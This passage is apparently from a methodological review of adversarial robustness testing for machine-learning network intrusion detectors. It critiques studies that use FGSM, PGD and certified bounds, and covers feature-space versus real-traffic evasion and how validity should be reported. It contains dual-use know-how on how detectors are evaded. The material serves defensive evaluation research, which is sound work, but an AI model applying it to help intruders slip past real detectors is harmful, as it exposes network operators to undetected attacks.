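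Later work hasn't solved this problem. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that results still depend heavily on an attack's settings, although AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks, has exposed many overestimates of robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, finds no single procedure that handles gradient masking in every kind of system. It also cites a benchmark of 16 models in which worst-case accuracy over many attacks was below random guessing, even for models whose average accuracy had improved. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) adds probe examples during training and reports weaknesses that standard evaluations missed.

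### Comparing two detectors

A fair comparison of detectors starts with the same false alarm rate on clean traffic, the same flows and the same perturbation budget, but the attack program can differ. If PGD is well suited to attacking one detector and useless against the other, the difference in its success rates reflects that suitability more than the detectors' robustness.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* comes close to this standard. It sets every detection threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate and tests each model with attacks that can work on it. SimBA can run on tree-based models, but it may skip over values that would evade detection. Suppose a tree classifies a flow as benign only if one feature is between 0.30 and 0.32, the flow's value is 0.25, and the budget is 0.1. SimBA tries 0.15 and 0.35 and misses that range. The study therefore adds a search that reads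 the trees' split points and tries values on either side of them.

The summary figure, 90.9% at a budget of 0.2, is the lowest detection rate under any single attack. The network's detection rate could be lower if a sample counted as missed whenever at least one of the attacks evaded detection.

### Does a random forest really collapse?

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* compares three models on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.2 million flows from internet-connected devices. The paper concludes that random forests are "catastrophically vulnerable" and recommends convolutional networks. The table shows accuracy over 12 traffic classes, with L∞ perturbation limits in z-score units.

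| Model | Clean | FGSM, 0.01 | PGD, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.1 | PGD, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Convolutional" network | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 49.5% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 51.3% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 26.6% | 28.0% |

The paper's headline comparison is 95.5% for the convolutional network and 26.8% for the forest. But the 95.5% was measured under FGSM, and it fell to 85.4% under PGD, the stronger attack. At a budget of 0.1, PGD left all three models between 28% and 30%, so they can hardly be ranked. The architecture labels are also misleading, because the "convolutional" network has six fully connected layers and no convolutions, and the LSTM, which is designed for sequences, receives each flow as a sequence of length one.

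The researchers attacked the forest only with examples computed on the "convolutional" network. This makes the forest's sharp drop more striking in one way, because a direct attack could only have done as well or better. These particular models do differ in robustness at a budget of 0.01, unless a better attack would bring the network down from 85% to below 27%.

Oddly, the FGSM examples reduced the performance of the network they were designed to fool by only 3.6 percentage points, but reduced the forest's by 73. The forest may be sensitive to almost any small change in its inputs, adversarial or not.

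A noise test could have settled this, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for the one the researchers ran, which added random noise with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. It reports only that the "convolutional" network handled changes in the data most gracefully, and marks the forest as unsuitable in a table of recommendations. If noise of 0.01 also reduced the forest's accuracy to about 27%, the problem would be general fragility.

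The cause may be the choice of features, which include each flow's identifier, port numbers and timestamp. The researchers split the flows at random into training and test sets, so if each intrusion ran during its own period, a forest could get nearly perfect accuracy by learning the times. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, a budget of 0.01 would move a timestamp by more than 14 minutes, possibly out of the period the forest had learned. Retraining without these fields would test this explanation. The researchers instead attribute the result to the trees' sharp decision boundaries, but their experiment can't separate the effect of those boundaries from that of the features.

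The forest's weighted F1 scores under FGSM suggest that it labelled nearly every flow benign and missed almost every intrusion. Weighted F1 combines missed flows and wrongly included ones. Benign flows make up 26.9% of the test set, so a model that labelled everything benign would have an accuracy of 26.9% and a weighted F1 score of about 0.114. The forest scored 0.112 to 0.116. However, the paper says that the forest's classification of benign traffic "essentially failed completely", which would mean many false alarms. A table of labels before and after the attack would show which account is right.

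The class-level results for the neural networks don't fully support the recommendations either. Under FGSM at a budget of 0.1, the F1 score for benign traffic fell the most, from nearly 1 to about 0.2, while the score for password guessing stayed relatively stable. The paper still recommends the "convolutional" network for recognising benign traffic, although it notes that the LSTM did better on this class under PGD.

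The paper also says that rare classes became undetectable in many cases, but one of them, ARP spoofing (impersonating another device on a local network), has only one test flow, which is too few to estimate an attack's success rate. The "convolutional" network's clean F1 score of 0.041 for this class means that it recognised that flow and gave the same label to about 47 others.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* found the opposite ranking after removing identifiers, ports and timestamps. At budgets up to 0.2, its random forest still detected at least 99.7% of malicious flows, compared with 90.9% for a real convolutional network. The forest also did better on a second dataset and when all the test flows came later in the recordings than the training flows.

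This doesn't prove that forests are generally more robust, because the attacks could change only 42 of the 82 features. The trees may have relied heavily on the other 40, an explanation the study offers but didn't test. The ACI-IoT-2023 attacks could change every feature. The two studies show that the ranking of architectures depends on the features and on which of them the attacker can change.

### What transfer attacks leave out

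Alatawi provides more evidence that robustness doesn't depend simply on whether a detector uses trees or neural networks. The detection rates and sample counts from the transfer study described in the first section imply these approximate success rates, pooled over its eight attacks.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neural network used to compute the attacks | 82% |
| Random forest | 71% |
| Another neural network | 32% |
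| LightGBM, a different tree-based model | 25% |

The two tree-based models differ more from each other than the random forest does from the first neural network. Alatawi attacked only that network directly, so the lower rates may partly reflect different weaknesses in the other models.

Success rates also varied with the attack. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool had medians of 82% to 88%, while the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner averaged 47%. The paper doesn't state a perturbation budget, so the more successful attacks may have made larger changes. Minimum-norm attacks are also at a disadvantage in transfer tests, because they stop just past the first model's decision boundary.

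The abstract gives an average success rate of 0.41 before any defence, but a later section gives 0.56. The detection rates and sample counts also imply about 0.56, so that figure is probably right.

The defence that reduced the average success rate to 0.03 is a group of LightGBM models. Seven of the eight attacks never succeeded against it, and the eighth succeeded 27% of the time. But its training data included flows altered by the same eight attacks as in the test, computed on the same neural network. A separate classifier was 97% accurate at identifying which attack had produced a flow, so the attacks leave recognisable traces that the defence may have learned to detect. SimBA or a search based on split points could test the defence directly.

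### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the detector's verdict on a particular sample. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because another attack might still succeed.

For tree-based models, an exact search can sometimes provide this proof. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* writes the evasion problem as a set of equations and inequalities and uses a solver to search for any permitted input that scores below the detection threshold. A flow is certified if the solver proves that no such input exists. At a budget of 0.5, the certified detection rate was at least 98.8% for the random forest and 99.3% for XGBoost. The solver left some flows undecided, so the rates could be as high as 99.3% and 99.7%, respectively.

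The results at a budget of 0.2 are slightly inconsistent. The solver certified 100.0% of flows for XGBoost after rounding, but the simpler search had left only 99.7% detected. No attack can disguise a certified flow, so the two tests must have differed in their flows, constraints or counting method.

Exact searches are usually too slow for large neural networks. Randomized smoothing is an alternative that works by adding random noise to the input many times and taking the most common verdict. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p* is the probability of the most common verdict, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, that verdict can't change within an L2 distance of:

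***R*** **= σ × Φ⁻¹(*****p*****)**, provided *p* is greater than 0.5

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies this to language models that classify flows. The method adds noise only to features that an attacker can set directly, such as the number of forward packets. It estimates *p* from 200 noisy copies of each flow. If all 200 get the same verdict, *p* is at least 0.966 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a certified distance of about 0.46 when σ is 0.25.

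Li's threat model gives attacks an L∞ budget, which must be converted to an L2 distance to compare it with the certified radius of 0.46. Moving 14 features by 0.05 each gives an L2 norm of 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19, which is within the radius. Moving them by 0.15 each gives about 0.56, which exceeds it. This certificate therefore covers an L∞ budget of 0.05 but not 0.15, though a flow without a certificate at 0.15 might still be robust.

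On two datasets, the method gave a correct and certified verdict for 55% to 100% of flows at a budget of 0.05. The language models needed training on noisy flows first. Without that training, they reached only 14% to 57%, even before the conversion to an L∞ budget. On a third dataset, good results required training on extra noisy copies.

These guarantees have several limits:

- They apply to the smoothed detector, which has to classify many noisy copies of each flow, and not to the original model.
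- Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because it relies on a random sample.
- They cover only the flows tested. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a proof for one set of samples says nothing certain about the next.
- They assume that the other features stay fixed. Adding a packet to a real flow also changes its packet rate, which Li's method treats as outside the attacker's direct control, so the altered flow may fall outside the certified region.

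### The CLEVER estimate

The CLEVER score estimates the smallest successful perturbation without running an attack. It measures the gradient at many random points near a sample to estimate how steeply the model's output can change. If the output has to fall by 1 for an attack to succeed and can't change faster than 2 per unit of distance, the perturbation must be at least 0.5.

That would be a guarantee if 2 were known to be the maximum slope. But CLEVER only estimates the maximum from a sample of points, and as Goodfellow points out, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". If the slope reaches 10 in a small region that the sampling missed, a perturbation of 0.1 might be enough.

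Gradient masking makes the error much worse. With a staircase function in front of the model, CLEVER would almost certainly sample only zero gradients and estimate, without any warning, that the output never changes. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the model's raw outputs, which avoids the rounding of extreme probabilities, and that sampling many points helps it escape small regions with masked gradients. It accepts that layers without usable gradients need separate treatment. These measures make the estimate more reliable but don't make it a guarantee.

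The ACI-IoT-2023 study also reports "CLEVER" scores as a certified robustness metric, but they are actually the average L2 distance between 100 flows of the same class. The calculation doesn't use the model, so the random forest and the neural networks would get identical scores on the same flows. A high score means that the flows in a class differ a lot from one another, but some could still be very close to a detector's decision boundary.

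## Does success on feature vectors mean that real traffic would get past the detector?

An intruder sends packets, and an extraction program computes the feature vector from them. Most of the attacks described so far instead edit the vector directly. When such an attack succeeds, the model misclassifies the edited vector, but there may be no traffic that would produce it.

### Totals, means and extremes

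Suppose a flow contains three packets of 100, 200 and 300 bytes, and FGSM perturbs four of its statistics with a budget of 0.06. Each statistic spans 1,000 bytes in the training data, so FGSM moves each one up or down by 60 bytes.

| Statistic | Computed from the packets | After FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Total bytes | 600 | 540 |
| Mean packet size | 200 | 260 |
| Smallest packet | 100 | 40 |
| Largest packet | 300 | 240 |

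Three packets with a mean of 260 bytes would total 780 bytes, not 540, and a mean can't exceed the largest value. FGSM uses the model's gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each feature, so the resulting statistics can contradict each other. A single value can also be impossible. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a TCP packet can't exceed 64 kilobytes and that some extraction programs cap a flow's duration.

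The 2019 attacks on Kitsune probably had this problem. Kitsune averages the same packets over five time spans, so a packet of a different size would normally change at least five statistics. The elastic net attack changed only about one statistic per sample in the first comparison. Clements and colleagues wrote that an attacker who understood the feature extractor could craft matching traffic, but they didn't try it.

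Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a general description of the difficulty. Let *z* be the real object, here a series of packets, and φ(*z*) its feature vector. A feature-space attack looks for a perturbation δ such that φ(*z*) + δ evades detection. A real attacker needs a change *T* to the packets themselves, which gives:

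**φ(*T*(*z*)) = φ(*z*) + δ + η**

The extra term η represents side effects, which are changes the attacker didn't intend but can't avoid. In the earlier example, adding one 100-byte packet raised the forward byte count and also changed four other statistics. Side effects can raise or lower the score. If the intended change lowers a score from 0.7 to 0.4 and the side effects add 0.15, the flow ends at 0.55 and still raises an alarm at a detection threshold of 0.5.

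An attacker can't simply run the extraction program backwards to find the right packets, because many packet sequences share the same features and some feature vectors match no sequence.

### Features, recordings and hosts

Verkerken and colleagues distinguish tests by where the researcher makes the change. In feature space, the researcher changes the model's input. In traffic space, the researcher changes a recording of packets, and the extraction program computes new features from it. In host space, the researcher carries out the attack differently on the attacking machine and records the resulting traffic.

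| Place of the change | What a success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature vector | The model misjudges these numbers | Whether any traffic produces them |
| Recorded packets | The extraction program and the model together miss this recording | Whether a network would carry these packets, and whether the intrusion would still work |
| Attacking host | The detector missed an attack that somebody ran | Whether the result holds for other networks, detectors and versions of the attack |

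An attacker would have to control the component that converts traffic into features to edit those features in a working system. That component is part of the detector, so Apruzzese and colleagues rank such attacks among the least realistic.

Editing recorded traffic is closer to reality than editing feature vectors, but Verkerken and colleagues object that intruders control only what their own machine sends, while the detector analyzes what the router captures. On the way, the network may delay, lose or resend packets, and the receiving machine may respond differently to altered packets. Even saving the change in a packet file can undo it, as happened to the timing attack that Bunzel and Siwakoti tested.

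A host-space test avoids these doubts because the network itself produces the data. The tester still has to show that the attack achieved its purpose, and a single run provides little evidence about other ways of carrying it out.

### The UNSW-NB15 study

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Espindola, Santin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often successful feature edits produce contradictory values. The detector was a neural network with three hidden layers of 100 units, trained on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled traffic. It received 49 features, 24 about timing and 25 about volume. The test set had 4,937 denial-of-service records, and the detector caught 4,788 of them at a threshold of 0.30. All the success rates are calculated as shares of those 4,788 records.

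FGSM and PGD each perturbed the timing features, the volume features and both groups together, under 14 L∞ budgets from 0.00001 to 0.1 with min-max scaling. FGSM tried up to 30 increasing step sizes and stopped at the first success. PGD took 30 steps from the original record, without random starts.

After each attack, the researchers converted the features back to their original units and applied eight consistency checks:

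- Total, forward and backward bytes each appear in two fields, which must match (three checks).
- The variance of the packet lengths must equal the square of their standard deviation.
- The mean packet length must lie between the smallest and the largest, for the whole flow, the forward packets and the backward packets (three checks).
- If a flow has no backward packets, 13 statistics about them must be zero.

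Seven of the eight checks apply to each flow, because the last one replaces the backward length check when there are no backward packets. All 4,937 unaltered records passed. A violation counts as new if the altered record fails a check that the original passed.

The table gives the results at the largest budget. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts and include only evasions that introduce no new violation.

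| Features changed | Attack | Evasions | Success rate | Consistent evasions | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | PGD | 3,895 | 81.35% | 1 | 0.02% |
| Both | PGD | 3,871 | 80.85% | 6 | 0.13% |
| Volume | FGSM | 3,467 | 72.41% | 45 | 0.9% |
| Timing | FGSM | 2,942 | 61.45% | 2,884 | 60.2% |
| Both | FGSM | 2,910 | 60.78% | 43 | 0.9% |
| Timing | PGD | 2,872 | 59.98% | 1,254 | 26.2% |

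The adjustment nearly reverses the ranking. The two attacks with the highest success rates now have the lowest, and PGD on timing features rises from last place to second.

The researchers also measured how much each attack disturbed the correlations between features. PGD had nearly the same success rate on volume features as on both groups, but the average correlation changed by 0.06 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. Attacks that included timing features reversed the sign of the correlation in 60 to 66 of the 219 strongly correlated pairs, while attacks on volume features alone reversed none.

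As a reference, the researchers also altered packet data before extraction and recomputed the features. Even the largest changes shifted the average correlation by only 0.016 to 0.034. No strongly correlated pair of features changed sign, and every record passed the checks. Passing is almost automatic, because statistics computed from the same packets will agree. The reference test mainly confirms that the checks don't reject altered traffic just for being unusual.

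Success on feature vectors doesn't show whether packet changes would evade the detector. Changing timestamps can regroup packets into different flows, so the researchers couldn't match altered records with the originals and didn't calculate a success rate. The packet changes also used a separate scale that can't be compared with the budgets for the feature edits.

### What the adjusted rates can and can't show

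Seven of the eight checks concern only volume. A timing edit can fail only the eighth, which tests for absent backward packets, and only if the flow has no backward packets. No check compares the mean gap between packets with the largest gap, for example, so some of the 2,884 "consistent" timing evasions may contain contradictions that nobody looked for. The results therefore don't establish that this detector is vulnerable to timing changes but safe from volume changes.

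In PGD's timing results, 1,618 of the 2,872 successful evasions (56%) violated the one relevant check, compared with 93 of the 1,916 failures (5%). All these violations gave timing values to backward packets that didn't exist. Those impossible values may have caused the evasions, but flows without replies may also have been easier to disguise for some other reason.

The low rates for volume are also hard to interpret, because the attacks weren't designed to pass the checks. If two fields hold the same byte count and the attack moves them in opposite directions, the flow fails the check. Copying one value into the other would repair the flow, which might still evade detection. An attack on both groups could also have matched the 60.2% of FGSM on timing features by leaving volume alone and making the same changes as the timing attack. The 0.13% therefore isn't evidence that the detector would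 resist an attack designed to produce consistent flows.

Real traffic may be unable to produce a record even if the record passes all eight checks. For example, a record could describe a flow of two packets, with a smallest packet of 100 bytes, a largest of 300, a mean of 250 and a total of 500. The mean lies between the smallest and largest sizes, and the total is twice the mean. But two packets of 100 and 300 bytes have a mean of 200, so this flow can't exist. The checks also don't require byte counts to be whole numbers.

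The study covers one trained network, one kind of intrusion and two attacks. The attacks also failed some basic sanity checks, as noted in the previous section, so even the unadjusted success rates may be too low.

### Repairing instead of discarding

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* gets a different result by repairing its flows. It checks eight identities among CICFlowMeter's features, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration. All unaltered test flows satisfied them. After the attacks, an average of 74% to 93% of flows broke each identity, depending on the attack and the budget. Even at the smallest budget, 0.05, the average was 74% to 81%.

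The study then reran most of its attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. The table shows the share of malicious flows that the detectors missed. The first two result columns use the most successful attack at budgets up to 0.2, and the last two use SimBA at a budget of 0.5.

| Model | Up to 0.2, no repair | Up to 0.2, repaired | SimBA at 0.5, no repair | SimBA at 0.5, repaired |
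|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| XGBoost | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network | 9.1% | 5.7% | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| Transformer | 5.4% | 6.8% | 33.3% | 34.4% |

Repair did not consistently weaken the attacks. It reduced the convolutional network's misses by more than a third at the lower budgets but raised the transformer's by about a quarter. None of the differences at 0.5 was statistically significant, though five training runs per model were enough to detect only fairly large effects.

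If this study had discarded the inconsistent flows, as was done for the adjusted UNSW-NB15 rates, most of its evasions would probably have disappeared too. Repairing the flows during the search is a better test of a detector because it measures what an attack can achieve within the rules, whereas discarding them measures how often an attack happens to obey those rules. However, the two studies used different data, models and identities, so repair might have lowered the success rate more on UNSW-NB15.

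The study acknowledges that a repaired flow still may not correspond to real packets. Some of the features its attacks could change, such as bytes per second, also depend on what the other machine sends back.

### When "benign" is the right answer

An edit can produce a possible flow and still not expose an error in the detector. Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025) applied two popular adversarial attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic in *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*. They suggest that the resulting misclassifications may come from distortion of the traffic classes rather than real weaknesses in the detector.

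For example, suppose a flood of 10,000 packets per second overwhelms a server, and an attack on the detector lowers the packet rate in the feature vector to 10. If the detector then classifies the vector as benign, it may well be right, because 10 packets per second wouldn't overwhelm the server. The experimenter counts this as a success only because the altered vector still carries the original's "attack" label.

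Atif and Ali's stress test moves the changeable features of each malicious flow towards the average benign flow. At full strength, the attack sets those features to the benign average in every malicious flow. Only the features that the attack can't change still distinguish these flows from ordinary traffic, and it isn't clear that a detector should raise an alarm on all these flows. Atif and Ali defend constrained feature edits as an established approximation of real evasion, but warn that their constraints don't guarantee that an attacker could produce the resulting flows.

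Catillo and colleagues call their result an initial warning, and it does not justify dismissing all feature-space evasions. A flood that still sends 9,900 packets per second after a change is essentially the same attack. The objection gets stronger as the budget grows, so a success rate at a small budget is better evidence of a real error than the same rate at a large one.

### Changing the attack on the host

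Verkerken and colleagues collected 316 papers, narrowed them to 201 with a keyword search, and read those by hand. In these papers, researchers nearly always altered previously recorded data. The reviewers found no clear case of a test in which the attacker simply ran the intrusion differently on a machine they controlled. One paper came close by altering the attacking host's network settings, but it didn't state what the attacker was assumed to be able to do. Only 12 of the 201 papers collected new data from a real network.

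Verkerken and colleagues then ran such a test. They trained five kinds of model to detect one version of a password-guessing attack, then tested them on a slightly different version that had the same goal and needed no additional access or privileges. The models detected at least 99.3% of the version they were trained on. The table shows how much of the second version they detected.

| Training data | Decision tree | Random forest | Gradient boosting | Support vector machine | Neural network |
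|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected CICIDS2017, all attacks | 21% | 7% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| Corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, first version only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Home network, first version only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| Home network, second version only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

More varied training data didn't necessarily help. On CICIDS2017, gradient boosting detected 98.6% of the unfamiliar version when the first version was the only malicious traffic in its training data. After training on every attack in the dataset, it detected almost none of it.

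Nobody can repeat an attack on the networks where the public datasets were recorded, so the researchers simulated the test traffic for the first two rows. The simulation isn't the main reason for the low rates, because the models generally caught between 73% and 99% of the familiar version when the researchers simulated it under 24 sets of network conditions. However, the random forest trained on the 2018 data caught none of it, so its 0% in the table may reflect the simulator more than the new version. The researchers didn't need to simulate traffic for the home network, which had more than 35 active devices.

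These zeros are less precise than they look, because flows from a single run of a guessing tool aren't independent. The problem was also easy to fix once known. After the researchers added most of the new flows to the training data, the models caught over 99.9% of the rest. This fix doesn't protect against the next version, and training on every possible version may not be feasible.

Verkerken and colleagues also tried to imitate the change by editing features. They scaled the packet and byte counts by the factor they expected from the way the tool works, and updated all the dependent features to keep the flows consistent. They then tested these artificial flows on five models that had been trained on the real version and detected practically all of it. Two of the models detected the imitations, and the other three caught none. A feature-space test would therefore have shown complete evasion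 of three models that detected almost all the real traffic.

### What feature-space tests are good for

Realistic tests take much longer. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) timed realistic and unrealistic attacks in three fields.

| Field | Unrealistic attack | Realistic attack | Ratio |
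|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.15 seconds | 0.57–0.7 seconds | 4–5 |
| Botnet traffic | 0.12 seconds | 0.95 seconds | 8 |
| Malware | 0.002 seconds | 45.3 seconds | 22,650 |

At these speeds, 10,000 altered malware samples would take 20 seconds with the fast method and more than five days with the slow one. Researchers also have to design the realistic attack and run it in isolation. A feature-space test needs only a public dataset and a standard library, and another laboratory can repeat it on the same vectors.

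Feature-space tests can also find weaknesses that matter for real traffic. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* first searches for evasive features, then for traffic that comes close to them without breaking the intrusion. Its evasion rate against Kitsune exceeded 97% in half of the cases. The feature-space search helped find the traffic, but the evidence of evasion comes from the traffic.

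It is less clear whether training on unrealistic examples protects a detector against realistic attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that it did for botnet detection, but helped only a little for text and not at all for malware. They explain the difference by how far the examples moved and in what direction. The unrealistic botnet examples moved in the same direction as the realistic ones and about as far, while the unrealistic malware examples moved in other directions and a much shorter distance. However, their "realistic" botnet attack was also a constrained feature-space attack, so the result doesn't show protection against altered packets. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025), in *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, compared FGSM with an attack that changes traffic before feature extraction, and they question whether training on feature-space examples protects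 a detector.

A defence can do very well in feature space and still be useless on a network. A detector that rejected every flow failing any of the eight checks from the UNSW-NB15 study would stop 3,894 of the 3,895 evasions by PGD on volume features. But flows computed from real packets pass those checks, so the filter would stop no intruder who sends packets. It would help only against someone who already had access to the detector's own data.

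The results of feature-space tests are sound as long as the claims are only about the model. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, for example, Nassiri et al. (2026) changed the features of network flows without protocol constraints. They describe the outcome as a "model-space vulnerability" instead of claiming that an attacker could send such traffic.

### Does a detector that survives small changes survive realistic ones?

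Another argument for feature-space tests is that they favour the attacker. Someone who can edit every feature value freely should do at least as well as someone who can only send packets, so if free editing fails to evade the detector, sending packets should fail too.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an evasion with real objects exists only if a feature-space evasion exists under the feature constraints that follow from the constraints on the real objects. They also prove that the converse holds only if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change with some valid change to the object. That condition roughly holds for images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but not for flow statistics that all depend on the same packets.

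The first result doesn't hold under a norm budget, because a realistic change can be far larger than the budget. Suppose a malicious flow has a scaled feature of 0.3, and the detector treats any value above 0.6 as benign. With a budget of 0.1, the feature can reach at most 0.4, so every attack within the budget fails, and a certificate would correctly confirm this. But an intruder whose ordinary choices produce a value of 0.8 would still get past the detector.

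Verkerken and colleagues found that some flow statistics were more than five times as large in one of their two versions as in the other, and that others were over 80% smaller. For comparison, a budget of 0.2 in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* lets an attack roughly double a typical feature. That study also keeps the statistics about the other machine's replies fixed, on the grounds that the attacker doesn't control them. But a server's replies depend on the attacker's behaviour, and some of the largest differences between the two versions were in the replies.

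The two studies used corrected versions of the same dataset. In one, an exact search certified that, for at least 99.8% of the malicious flows, no permitted change within a budget of 0.2 could get the flow past a random forest. In the other, a random forest trained on all the attacks in the dataset caught 7% of an unfamiliar version of one of them. The forests were different and were trained differently, so the comparison isn't strict. But both results could easily be true of the same model, because the certificate covers only flows close to known ones.

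If an attack fails under norm-bounded changes, realistic changes might still succeed unless the budget covers every feature vector that the intrusion could produce and the search within it is exhaustive. A budget that large would probably also include many benign flows.

### Reporting validity

The simplest measure counts a success only if the altered sample also passes the validity checks:

**joint rate** = detected malicious samples that evade after the attack and pass every check / all malicious samples detected before the attack

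Answering this requires a count of the samples that both evade the detector and have no new violation. Multiplying the two separate rates can give the wrong answer. PGD on timing features evaded detection on 59.98% of the UNSW-NB15 records, and 64.3% of all the altered records had no new violation. The product is 38.5%, but only 26.2% met both conditions, because violations were more common among the records that evaded detection.

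A joint rate also depends on the list of checks. Adding a check can never raise the rate, so two rates are comparable only if they come from the same list. The paper should report the list, the tolerance for rounding, and how many unaltered samples pass. If 5% of real flows fail a check, the check is wrong or the extraction program has a bug. The paper should also report whether the attack discarded invalid samples at the end or repaired them during the search.

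Another option is to give doubtful successes less weight. Silva (2025), in *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, presents a testing tool that lowers an attack's success rate when the altered samples are invalid or far from the originals. Silva also found that success rates fell after the samples were adjusted to make them valid. A weighted score is convenient for ranking, but very different results can produce the same score. If an invalid success counts as half a success, a score of 40% could mean that 40 of 100 attempts gave valid evasions, or that 80 gave invalid ones. An intruder could use only the valid ones, so reports need to give the unweighted counts next to the score.

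Neither measure shows that the intrusion still works. Pierazzi and colleagues propose testing this directly by running the original and altered objects through the same automated tests and requiring the same results. For a port scan, a test could compare the lists of open ports from the two scans. For password guessing, it could check that the server received the same guesses, and for a denial of service, it could check that the service slowed down as much. The results should also include the time taken, because a scan that takes a month instead of a minute may no longer serve its purpose.

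Besides preserved function, they ask for a list of the changes available to the attacker, an assessment of whether the result would look plausible to a person, and evidence that it survives ordinary processing. On a network, that processing would include whatever routers and extraction programs do to the packets before the model receives any numbers.

A study that goes from features to working traffic can report how many samples remain at each stage. The counts here are invented.

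| Stage | Samples left | Share of detected samples |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before the attack | 1,000 | 100% |
| Edited features evade the model | 600 | 60% |
| Edited features also pass the checks | 200 | 20% |
| Real traffic aimed at those features evades the detector | 80 | 8% |
| The intrusion also still works | 60 | 6% |

The 6% is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against this detector, because the procedure follows up only evasions that began as feature edits. A host-space test might find others.

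Flows may no longer be a sensible unit to count in the last two stages. If a change in timing splits one connection into three flows and the detector flags one of them, two thirds of the flows have evaded detection, but the operator still gets an alarm. Counting whole intrusions avoids this problem. An intrusion counts as an evasion only if it achieves its goal and none of its traffic raises an alarm.
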